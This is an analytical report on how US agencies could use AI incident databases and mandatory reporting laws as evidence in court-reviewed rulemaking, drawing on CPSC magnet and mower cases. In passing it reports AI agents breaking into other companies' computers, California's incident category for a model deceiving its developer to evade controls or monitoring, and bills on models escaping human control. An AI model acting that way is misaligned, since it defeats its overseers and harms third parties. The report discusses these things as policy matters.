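# AI incident reports as evidence of risk in rulemaking

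## What a safety rule must prove, and what incident reports can offer

An AI incident report describes one event in which an AI system failed or did harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a software agent entering a computer without permission. Users, journalists, researchers and developers write these reports, often without anyone checking them. The reports matter to regulators because a US agency must show that a product poses a risk before restricting it, and past failures are the obvious place to start looking for evidence.

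The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has long used injury data to write rules for lawn mowers, swimming-pool slides and small magnets, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done the same with reports of illness among people who took a drug or a dietary supplement. Manufacturers challenged several of these rules in court, and judges had to decide how much the data could prove. Their decisions are the closest guide to how a court would treat an AI rule that is based on incident reports.

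### From proposal to court

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. To make a binding rule, it normally follows the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs federal agencies. It publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment, considers the comments, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. This can take years. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed one such rule in September 2012, took comments, held a public hearing, and issued the final text in October 2014. That rule was at issue in *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016), a decision of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver.

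The final rule may differ from the proposal as long as it is a "logical outgrowth" of it, meaning that interested parties should have anticipated the change. They also have good reason to object early, because a court will generally refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised with the agency, unless the problem was obvious.

A reviewing court ordinarily looks only at the administrative record, which consists of the documents and data the agency considered. In the 2016 case, both the magnet seller and the CPSC sent the judges letters containing newer evidence. The Tenth Circuit considered neither letter because the CPSC did not have that evidence when it made the rule, although the agency could reopen the record and use the evidence in a second attempt at the rule. Likewise, an agency defending an AI rule could not rely on an incident that came to light after the final rule, or on one that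 staff read about in the newspaper but never put in the file.

### How a court checks the facts

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court set out the modern form of this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about the government's withdrawal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts it found led to its choice. Its action fails the test if it overlooks an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. If the agency's explanation is weak, judges may not substitute a better one of their own.

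Some statutes word the standard differently. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a court may uphold a safety rule only if "substantial evidence on the record taken as a whole" supports the CPSC's findings. Substantial evidence means evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. Judges do not have to agree with the conclusion and may not reweigh the evidence, but they must consider any evidence in the record against it.

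In footnote 8 of its 2016 magnet decision, the Tenth Circuit explained that there is "no substantive difference" between the substantial-evidence and arbitrary-and-capricious tests when the latter is used to check factual support, because a factual judgment is arbitrary if it rests on evidence no reasonable mind would accept. The court relied in part on a 1984 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The arbitrary-and-capricious test also covers the agency's reasoning and its choice of policy. Courts once assumed that substantial evidence was the stricter test, and the magnet seller argued this in 2016. Trade groups repeated the argument in *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), which concerned the CPSC's second magnet rule, and the Tenth Circuit rejected it again.

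An agency does not need perfect data to meet these requirements. The Tenth Circuit accepted in 2025 that agencies often lack it, and courts ask them to acknowledge the limits of their data and explain their decision reasonably. Courts tolerate more uncertainty when the subject makes more of it unavoidable, but the Tenth Circuit held in 2016 that a "mere possibility" is not enough. Agencies can therefore include incomplete incident reports in a rulemaking record, but it is unclear how strong a finding those reports can support.

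### What the agency has to find

How demanding that finding is depends on the statute. Before it issues a safety standard, the CPSC must make findings on the degree and nature of the risk, the number of products affected, the public's need for them, and ways to reduce the risk with less disruption to business. It must also conclude, among other things, that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury", that its benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

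"Unreasonable" here does not mean "large". Both magnet decisions quote a balancing test that the courts borrowed from the law of accidents, in which severity, "factored by the likelihood of the injury", must offset the harm that the rule does to manufacturers and consumers. As a formula:

severity of injury × likelihood of injury ≥ burden of the rule

Greater severity can thus offset lower likelihood, and vice versa. An injury that costs $1,000 and happens to one user in 100 has the same expected cost, $10 per user, as an injury that costs $1 million and happens to one user in 100,000.

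The Fifth Circuit's *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980) illustrates the test. The blades of walk-behind power mowers were injuring about 77,000 people a year in the United States, and some 9,900 of those injuries involved the loss of a finger or toe. Among other things, the CPSC required that a foot-shaped probe be unable to reach the blade from the rear of the mower or through the chute that throws out the cut grass. Manufacturers accepted the requirement for the rear. For the chute, the record contained a study of 36 foot injuries, only one of which occurred when an operator put a foot into the chute while holding the handle.

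The Fifth Circuit struck down the chute requirement. The judges reasoned that losing toes is serious, but not so serious that even a remote risk of it is unreasonable. The CPSC therefore needed substantial evidence that such injuries were significantly likely, and one case from a non-random sample could not provide it. The court also quoted an earlier ruling that required a "real, and not a speculative" risk.

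Two other parts of the opinion help regulators. The court said that even "a very remote possibility" of an extremely severe injury could be an unreasonable risk, if the rule would effectively reduce that risk without unduly raising the product's price or limiting its usefulness. It also upheld a strength test for the mower's protective shields without requiring a count of injuries from broken ones, because the need for shields was already established and a shield that falls off gives no protection. So an agency can sometimes rely on reasoning when injury data are missing, at least when it starts from a danger it has already proved.

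### The missing statute for frontier AI

As of the start of December 2026, no US agency appears to have general authority to regulate frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Agencies keep their powers within their own fields, such as the FDA's over medical devices that contain AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the government early access to their models. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not create general authority to regulate these models, and an executive order could not give an agency regulatory power that Congress had withheld.

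So no law yet determines what a regulator would have to prove about a frontier model, and the proposals differ a good deal. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It would require notice and comment for its regulations, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model by emergency order on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. This finding has a severity threshold and a loose standard of likelihood, but no equivalent to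 the burden side of the CPSC's formula. Elsewhere the bill does include a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A court could set aside a final emergency order if it was arbitrary or capricious, or otherwise unlawful. On factual questions, that test would probably be no easier for the government to meet than "substantial evidence", because the House of Representatives bill sends appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which treated the two tests as the same in a 1984 decision.

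Other proposals have different requirements. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the first dispute would be over whether such an incident had occurred. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review covered models for dangerous capabilities before release, whether or not anything had gone wrong, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The AI developer Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. It could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk, with casualty and damage thresholds much like those of the FRONTIER Act, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes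 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Any of these may change or fail. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors was reworking the bill and might go ahead without the other. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

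### Three kinds of data

The best injury data come from a probability sample, in which every unit has a known chance of selection. The CPSC's National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects emergency-room records from a sample of roughly a hundred US hospitals. If a hospital had a one-in-50 chance of selection, each injury it records stands for about 50 across the country. Adding up these weights gives a national estimate, with a margin of error that statisticians can calculate. But emergency-room doctors write down what they need to treat the patient, so, as the Tenth Circuit noted in 2025, they may record that a child swallowed a magnet but not which product it came from. Some NEISS data also cannot support a national estimate, such as the study of 36 mower injuries, whose cases were not a random sample.

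Spontaneous reports depend on someone choosing to report. Doctors and patients can report a suspected drug reaction to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. The agency stores these reports, along with those that manufacturers must pass on, in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The CPSC keeps comparable files, which often identify the product when hospital records do not. According to the Tenth Circuit in 2016, investigators could trace a greater share of these files than of the hospital records to the magnets in question. But the CPSC calls the files "anecdotal" and does not use them for national estimates, because no one knows what fraction of injuries they capture. An agency may well have to count injuries from one source and identify the product from another.

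Most AI incident databases belong to a third kind, since their editors work largely from press reports. An event gets in only if somebody noticed it, a journalist thought it worth a story and a database editor found that story. Each step favours novel and dramatic events over routine ones. Such a database can show that a type of failure happens, and it may describe single cases in depth. It has no sampling weights and usually no record of how much people used the system, so a rise in entries may reflect more failures, more use or more reporters covering the subject.

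### The questions an agency must answer

To turn incident reports into a finding that survives review, an agency has to answer a series of questions, and an error in an early answer carries through to all the later ones.

1. Did it happen? A report can be mistaken or invented, and a story that five outlets repeat is still one event.
2. Was it this product? The first magnet rule failed in part because about nine in ten of the injury reports behind it only "possibly" involved the magnets that the CPSC wanted to restrict.
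3. How often does it happen? A count needs a denominator, such as the number of users, hours or runs, and some allowance for the events that nobody reported.
4. Was the product the cause? People fall ill after taking a supplement for all sorts of reasons, a difficulty the FDA had to face when it banned the herbal stimulant ephedra in 2004. Someone who acted on a chatbot's advice might have done the same without it.
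5. How bad could it get? The mower decision leaves room for rare and extreme harms, but an agency still has to show that the danger is real when the worst has not happened.
6. Did the public see the evidence? People cannot usefully comment on reports that the agency keeps to itself, and AI developers have trade secrets and security flaws to protect. The House of Representatives bill would have the largest developers publish redacted copies of their outside safety assessments, while exempting the versions they give the government from freedom-of-information requests.

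## Where reports of AI incidents come from

Most AI incident reports that a regulator could use are in databases built from press coverage. Private groups and one intergovernmental body run these databases. Far fewer reports come from companies that were legally required to file them. Officials can question a company about a report it filed, but the public may never see that report.

### Databases built from the news

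Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that companies were repeating the same mistakes because AI had no shared record of failures like the one in aviation. Anyone can submit a link to a news story, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. The AIID's *About* page lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and anonymous contributors, the next largest group, with 156. The database had issued 1,618 incident numbers by the end of July 2026, so Atherton has contributed roughly half of its incidents.

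The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 1 October 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. To decide whether the system played a part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause. Deliberate misuse counts, so a voice-cloning scam is an incident even if the cloning software worked perfectly. A wrong answer that nobody relied on is normally not an incident, and neither is a service outage that only annoyed people, even thousands of them. Editors put dangers that have not yet led to a harmful event, such as a newly discovered security flaw, in a separate category called "issues".

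The guide's "near harm" is narrower than the usual idea of a near miss, because something outside the AI system must have prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that has started moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built in. A regulator worried about severe accidents would want to know about both kinds of event, since the last safeguard could fail any time it is needed.

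The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that leaves almost all of this work to software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label, so an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as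 the type of harm and its severity.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD does not independently verify the news stories behind its entries and warns that the entries may contain errors and omissions.

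This method produces far larger numbers than the AIID's. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from about 18,100 in early October, or some 25 more each day. Part of the reason is that the monitor counts even general warnings and predictions as hazards. One entry consists of the head of the investment company SoftBank telling a conference that advanced AI could become dangerous. The newest entry in December was a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that AI could cause a collapse in house and gold prices, which the monitor's own summary described as speculative. The software also makes clear mistakes, such as labelling a North Korean test of an AI-guided missile an incident although the summary mentioned no actual harm. An agency that cited the OECD total as a count of AI failures would have to explain entries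 like these to a court.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) works more like the AIID. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe both as voluntary databases that invite submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. The AIAAIC also includes controversies. Both databases draw on similar public reports, so an event recorded in both may rest on a single newspaper article.

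The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs an incident tracker that takes all its incidents from the AIID. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models sort these incidents by type of risk, because there are now too many reports for people to classify carefully. The tracker also rates the harm in each incident across ten categories. MIT's severity scores are therefore produced by a model from the press reports in the AIID. An agency that cited both the AIID and the MIT tracker would be citing the same evidence twice.

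The count also depends on how each database handles several stories about one event. The AIID attaches them to one incident number, along with any later lawsuit, recall or regulator's notice. It calls a separate event a "variant" if the system, causes and harm are much the same as in a known incident. The OECD's software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to each new one, then uses a language model to check whether any of them belong together. The monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD concedes that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events.

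The comparison misses some duplicates even within that period. In early October 2026 the monitor had two entries about one faked video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor. It also had three overlapping entries about cyberattacks on South Korean financial firms, and two of those entries mentioned the same 146 housing-loan agents. An agency would need to remove such duplicates before counting incidents.

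### How a court filing became incident 1558

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. The motion contained AI-generated legal errors. The AIID lists this as incident 1558, and the editors' guide uses it repeatedly as an example, so readers can follow how a public document becomes a database record.

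The process starts when someone submits a source document, known in the database as a report. The submitter enters its web address, title, author, publication date and full text, leaving out advertisements and menus but changing none of the wording. An editor then searches the database for the event using the names of the firm, the case and the court. If the event is already there, the editor adds the report to the existing record. If not, the editor checks that there was a specific event, that AI contributed to it and that somebody suffered a real consequence. A false citation in a private draft would normally fail this check, but it becomes an incident once a lawyer files it, because the court and the other parties then have to deal with it.

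Next the editor chooses a date. The guide recommends the day of the harmful event over the day a newspaper wrote about it, so the editor uses the filing date. The editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags everyone involved. For this case the guide pairs each specific name with a general class: Sullivan & Cromwell with law firms, the bankruptcy court with courts, and the parties to the case with parties to legal proceedings.

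The guide forbids editors to guess which company made the AI tool, for instance from a law firm's clients or a chatbot's popularity. This is a sensible rule for an archive, but it means an accurate record can be useless to a regulator who wants to restrict a particular product.

A record's title can change later. In August, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed the new record under a title stating that the firm "Reportedly Filed" a motion with AI-generated errors. The model title in the October guide has no "reportedly". Under the guide, editors may drop such words once an institution has admitted an event or a court has made a finding, but should keep "allegedly" for claims still in dispute. The title therefore gives readers a rough idea of how firm the evidence is, but they can confirm this only from the attached documents.

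### What the editors cannot settle

Editors often do not know when an incident began, or whether to count it as one event or many. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes these difficulties, based on a database that then held a little over 750 incidents. One of those incidents is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and the harm went on for years as children were taken into foster care. The database has a single entry for the scandal, although each family could have had its own. Another entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, because the reports did not give enough detail to tell the crashes apart.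 The number of entries in the database is therefore not the number of harmful events, even of those the editors know about.

The editors cannot find out other facts. Outsiders seldom know which version of a model was running, and sometimes the developer does not know either, because a customer had altered the system or nobody had kept the logs. Paeth and colleagues point out that cause is even harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system. They expect some of this information to be missing even where the law requires companies to report.

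One classification scheme that researchers have applied to the database marks each statement about an incident as known or potential and records the text that supports it. A regulator could partly remedy the uncertainty in incident reports by doing the same in its own record. A court would then see that the agency had not treated guesses as facts.

In an older exercise, annotators sorted 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database by whether harm had occurred. They found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44.

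Atherton and McGregor write in the 2026 guide that the database records public allegations, and that inclusion does not establish that an allegation is true. They warn researchers against using its counts to compare the safety of products without a defensible measure of exposure. An editor may reclassify a record or remove it from the incident collection if later reporting shows that AI was probably not involved. Merging two names for the same company can also change that company's total. An agency that relies on an entry should therefore put a dated copy in its administrative record, together with the news stories and court papers behind it.

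Growth in the database also reflects what the editors choose to look for. Atherton counted 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July. At least 15 of those 148 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed faked videos around an election there and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurred. Some of the other new entries concern events from as far back as 2020.

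The OECD's website shows incidents as a share of all AI news events, and that share has fallen. The denominator measures how much journalists write about AI rather than how much people use it. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time, but a theme's share can fall while the harm it describes is growing.

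A company fighting a rule would also ask who funds the data. The Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit behind the AI Incident Database, gets substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. In 2026 the database announced a one-year trial partnership with a small number of AI safety and compliance organisations, which receive early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". Firms that sell compliance services may well gain from a longer list of AI failures. There is no sign that the partners choose the entries, and the objection carries little weight against an agency that cites the underlying documents, though it carries more against one that cites the database's totals.

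### Laws that require companies to report

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, to see what AI policy could learn from them. They describe any reporting system by seven choices:

- its purpose, which is either to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, violations of rights or breaches of security
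- how close to harm an event must have come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with the report

One scale for describing how close an event came to harm starts with a hazard, which is a flaw in the system. Next is a situation, in which the flaw meets the outside world, followed by a near miss or a harm event.

The purpose of a reporting system affects most of the other choices about it. People report their own mistakes more freely when they do not expect punishment, but an authority that wants to hold a company to account needs names and the power to impose penalties. Few systems both encourage open reporting and hold companies to account. Rulemaking fits neither purpose neatly, because the agency needs many reports to show a pattern and enough detail in each to identify the product.

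Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021 under a standing general order, which it last revised in June 2025.

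| Duty | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
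| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
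| NHTSA standing general order | A crash in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance was in use within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes of automated vehicles | NHTSA, which publishes the data with some details removed |

Near misses mostly fall outside these duties. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

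1. death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, alters them or steals them
2. death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
3. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass

The fourth kind requires no harm, but the model must have used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, would not meet this definition if it had not deceived anyone at its own developer.

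European law is no broader, defining a serious incident as one that has led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes somewhat further and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, which developers should report within five days. The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act will probably yield few reports for some time, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

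NHTSA's order covers much less serious events than the other laws do, but it requires reports only of crashes. A voluntary database can include events that the order leaves out. For example, the AIID has an entry for a Zoox robotaxi that crossed into the opposing lane in August 2025 and stopped near oncoming traffic. If no collision resulted, the order did not require a report.

Leaving out near misses matters because they make up most of what goes wrong. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They conclude that mandatory reporting suits severe events and that voluntary channels should collect the rest.

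A duty to report also depends on the company's own judgement of whether an event qualifies. Car makers once exploited vague federal rules on safety defects by denying that a fault concerned safety. Wei and Heim recount one case in which the manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same fault. Some state laws on data breaches used to exempt encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. AI developers will face a similar temptation to avoid reporting when a rule uses a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk", which has no agreed measure.

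None of the five duties requires a company to report how much people used the system. A California report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to include the number of users or the hours of operation. Even NHTSA's order does not require companies to report the miles driven, so anyone calculating a crash rate must find the mileage elsewhere.

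Access to the reports is the other difficulty. NHTSA's crash data are public, but California exempts its incident reports from the state's public records law. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. It could show that critical incidents happen, but it could hardly support a finding about one developer's model. The state may pass the reports themselves to the federal government, but they would help a federal agency make rules only if it could defend its use of confidential evidence in court.

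### A federal system and the fear of lawsuits

Congress has so far considered mainly voluntary reporting. Two bills from 2024 would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the federal government, set up or explore a voluntary system. The government's advisory committee on AI recommended adverse-event reporting, with the FDA as a model. H.R. 9333, introduced in the House in June 2026, would first define terms such as hazard, failure, misuse and safety incident, and then look for a route to federal reporting that starts with voluntary measures. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the definitions and thresholds.

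He advises governments to collect security incidents first. Governments have decades of experience sharing information about software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that sharing it helps them too. Reports of harm to users are more contentious because they can increase a company's liability. The advice is politically shrewd, but it would leave out most of what the AIID contains. Only 11 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 were in its group for AI agents and cybersecurity. Another 11 involved chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal dangers, and 18 involved robotaxis, robots and other physical systems. A security register would be much more useful for a rule about cyberattacks by frontier models than for one about chatbots for teenagers.

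Fear of liability also helps explain why companies share so little. Someone who sues over a defective product must show that it caused harm, and their lawyers most want to find a candid internal account of that harm. They can get it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. Plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI, and the chatbot company Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide.

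Companies keep records of user complaints, bugs and model flaws, which contain much of the same information as incident reports but do not describe it as harm. McGregor recommends that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might well make the products safer, but it would leave regulators worse off, because the company would fix the fault without producing an account of the injury that an agency could put in its record.

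The complaints that users send to AI developers may be the best available evidence of incidents. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product went to the retailer or service provider, and only 10% went to a public authority. For a chatbot, the service provider is often the developer.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System reduces the fear of punishment that can discourage people from reporting incidents. Pilots and other staff send their reports to NASA, which runs the system because it has no power over airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing,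 because developers compete fiercely and already disclose little about their models. An agency may also need to ask follow-up questions before it can link a failure to a product, which is hard to do when reports are anonymous.

There is some evidence that compulsory reporting works even when it exposes companies to enforcement. Kesari (2023) found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Companies may have taken more care because they knew they would have to disclose breaches. The litigation objection is therefore a better argument against relying on voluntary reports than against requiring them. Legislators could also address the objection by limiting the use of incident reports in private lawsuits while still letting the regulator use them.

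### How the sources compare

The table sets these sources beside the CPSC's hospital data (NEISS) and the FDA's adverse-event reports (FAERS), which courts already know.

| Source | Who reports | Who checks the facts | Sampling | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public and the editors, mostly from news stories and court papers | Editors check what the documents state, not whether it is true | None; depends on press coverage and editors' research | None |
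| OECD monitor | Software, from a news feed | Nobody; language models classify the stories | None; takes AI-related events from one feed | AI news events, not use |
| AIAAIC repository | The public | The repository filters submissions | None | None |
| MIT tracker | Nobody directly; it reuses AIID reports | Nobody; language models classify the reports | As for the AIID | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developers; in California, also the public | State officials may review reports | None; meant to capture every qualifying incident | None required |
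| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | Developers and providers | Providers investigate; authorities can follow up | None; meant to capture every serious incident | None required |
| NHTSA standing general order | Vehicle makers and operators | NHTSA can investigate | None; meant to capture every qualifying crash | None required; mileage comes from elsewhere |
| NEISS | Hospitals, from emergency-room records | Medical staff confirm the injury, but not always the product | Probability sample of roughly 100 hospitals | None built in; national estimates can be divided by sales or population |
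| FAERS | Patients and doctors by choice; manufacturers by law | The FDA can follow up, but a report does not prove the cause | None | None; prescription or sales figures come from elsewhere |

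## Tying each report to the regulated product

Once an agency has established that an event took place, it must show that the event involved the product it wants to restrict. The Tenth Circuit has examined this step twice, in cases about the same kind of magnet and with injury data from the same hospital database. The CPSC lost *Zen Magnets* in 2016 and won *MagnetSafety.org* in 2025. Between the two cases, the agency mainly changed how it used its hospital records, which were not much better the second time.

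### The 86 reports behind the first rule

The magnets are balls about five millimetres across. Importers began selling them in large numbers in 2009 as desk toys, usually in sets of 100 or more. A child who swallows two of them may need surgery, because they clamp together through the walls of the intestine and kill the tissue in between. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Magnet Sets* (2014) required any magnet small enough to swallow to have a flux index, a measure of magnetic pull, of 50 or less. The magnets in most sets measured 400 to 500, so the rule would have taken those sets off the market.

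To estimate how many injuries the rule would prevent, the CPSC searched emergency-room records from January 2009 to June 2012 for words that suggested the product, and based its estimate on 86 reports. Nine of them mentioned a brand name, which identified the product. The other 77 contained phrases such as "magnetic marble" or "BB size magnet", which fit the product but could also fit something else. The agency calculated from these reports that the rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year and save $28.6 million.

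The Tenth Circuit objected that only about a tenth of the reports certainly involved the magnets. The true figure was about 90 injuries a year if none of the doubtful reports involved them, and about 900 if all of them did. The CPSC had given the judges little help in deciding where in that range the figure fell, and they compared its finding with the vague cancer estimates in *Gulf South*, an earlier case that the agency had lost. The court did not object to the keyword search or to scaling up from a sample of hospitals.

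The range was so wide that, on the CPSC's own figures, the rule's benefits could have been well above or well below its costs. The agency put the economic loss from the rule at about $6 million, plus an unknown loss to people who enjoyed the magnets. If every injury cost about the same, preventing 900 of them a year would save $28.6 million, but preventing 90 would save only $2.9 million. The rule would have needed to prevent roughly 190 injuries a year to cover the $6 million alone. The court did not make this calculation, and it declined to say how many injuries would justify a rule.

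The CPSC argued that its count was, if anything, too low. The keyword search had probably missed some cases, and medical experts thought that published research undercounted these injuries. The court replied that it was concerned about the estimate's uncertainty, not its size. Nobody could trace the missed cases to the magnets either, and the experts had not said how large the undercount was. An undercount of unknown size makes the estimate more uncertain, because it raises the top of the range without raising the bottom.

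The reports that people sent directly to the agency identified the product better. When the agency proposed the rule, it had 50 such reports of children swallowing magnets, of which 38 certainly involved magnet sets and five possibly did. But in 2014 it did not use these reports to estimate how many of the doubtful hospital cases were likely to have involved magnet sets.

### Why did injuries fall before the rule?

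The court also faulted the timing of the data. In May 2012 the CPSC contacted 13 importers of magnet sets, and most agreed to stop selling. The largest firm in the market closed at the end of that year. Sales, which had totalled about 2.7 million sets from 2009 to mid-2012, fell to fewer than 25,000 a year.

Injuries fell too. The CPSC received 13 direct reports of swallowed magnets for 2010, 19 for 2011 and 52 for 2012, then 13 for 2013 and two for 2014. The 2014 figure overstates the decline, because it covers only the period to 24 June and reports often reach the agency long after the event. The court quoted it without mentioning either limitation. But the hospital estimates also fell, from an average of 610 emergency-room visits a year up to June 2012 to 580 a year over the five years to December 2013. For the five-year average to be that low, there must have been only about 510 visits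 a year in the last 18 months.

The CPSC nevertheless calculated the rule's benefits entirely from data before July 2012. It explained that the market before enforcement best showed what would happen without the agency's intervention. The Tenth Circuit called this explanation conclusory. A mandatory toy standard already prohibited the sale of such magnets as toys for children under 14, and most of the victims were children. If enforcing that standard was bringing injuries down, a new rule might not be necessary. The court held that an agency that knows of a significant change in its data must either account for the change or explain why it relies only on the older figures.

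The Consumer Product Safety Commission had a good answer elsewhere in the same document, where it explained why it could not rely on recalls and voluntary agreements. They come only after children have been hurt, and they do not bind new importers. Chinese factories could supply anyone who wanted to enter the market, and one company, Zen Magnets, was still selling. These facts suggest that the fall in injuries might not last. But the agency used them only to reject recalls as an alternative to the rule and never connected them to the injury figures, and a court may not make that connection for it.

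The two faults also made each other worse. Sales fell by about 97%, but estimated hospital visits fell by only about 16%. Families still had sets bought earlier, which explains some of the gap. But the CPSC assumed that a set lasted about a year, so a company's lawyer could fairly ask whether many of the "possible" cases had involved magnet sets at all.

### The dissent

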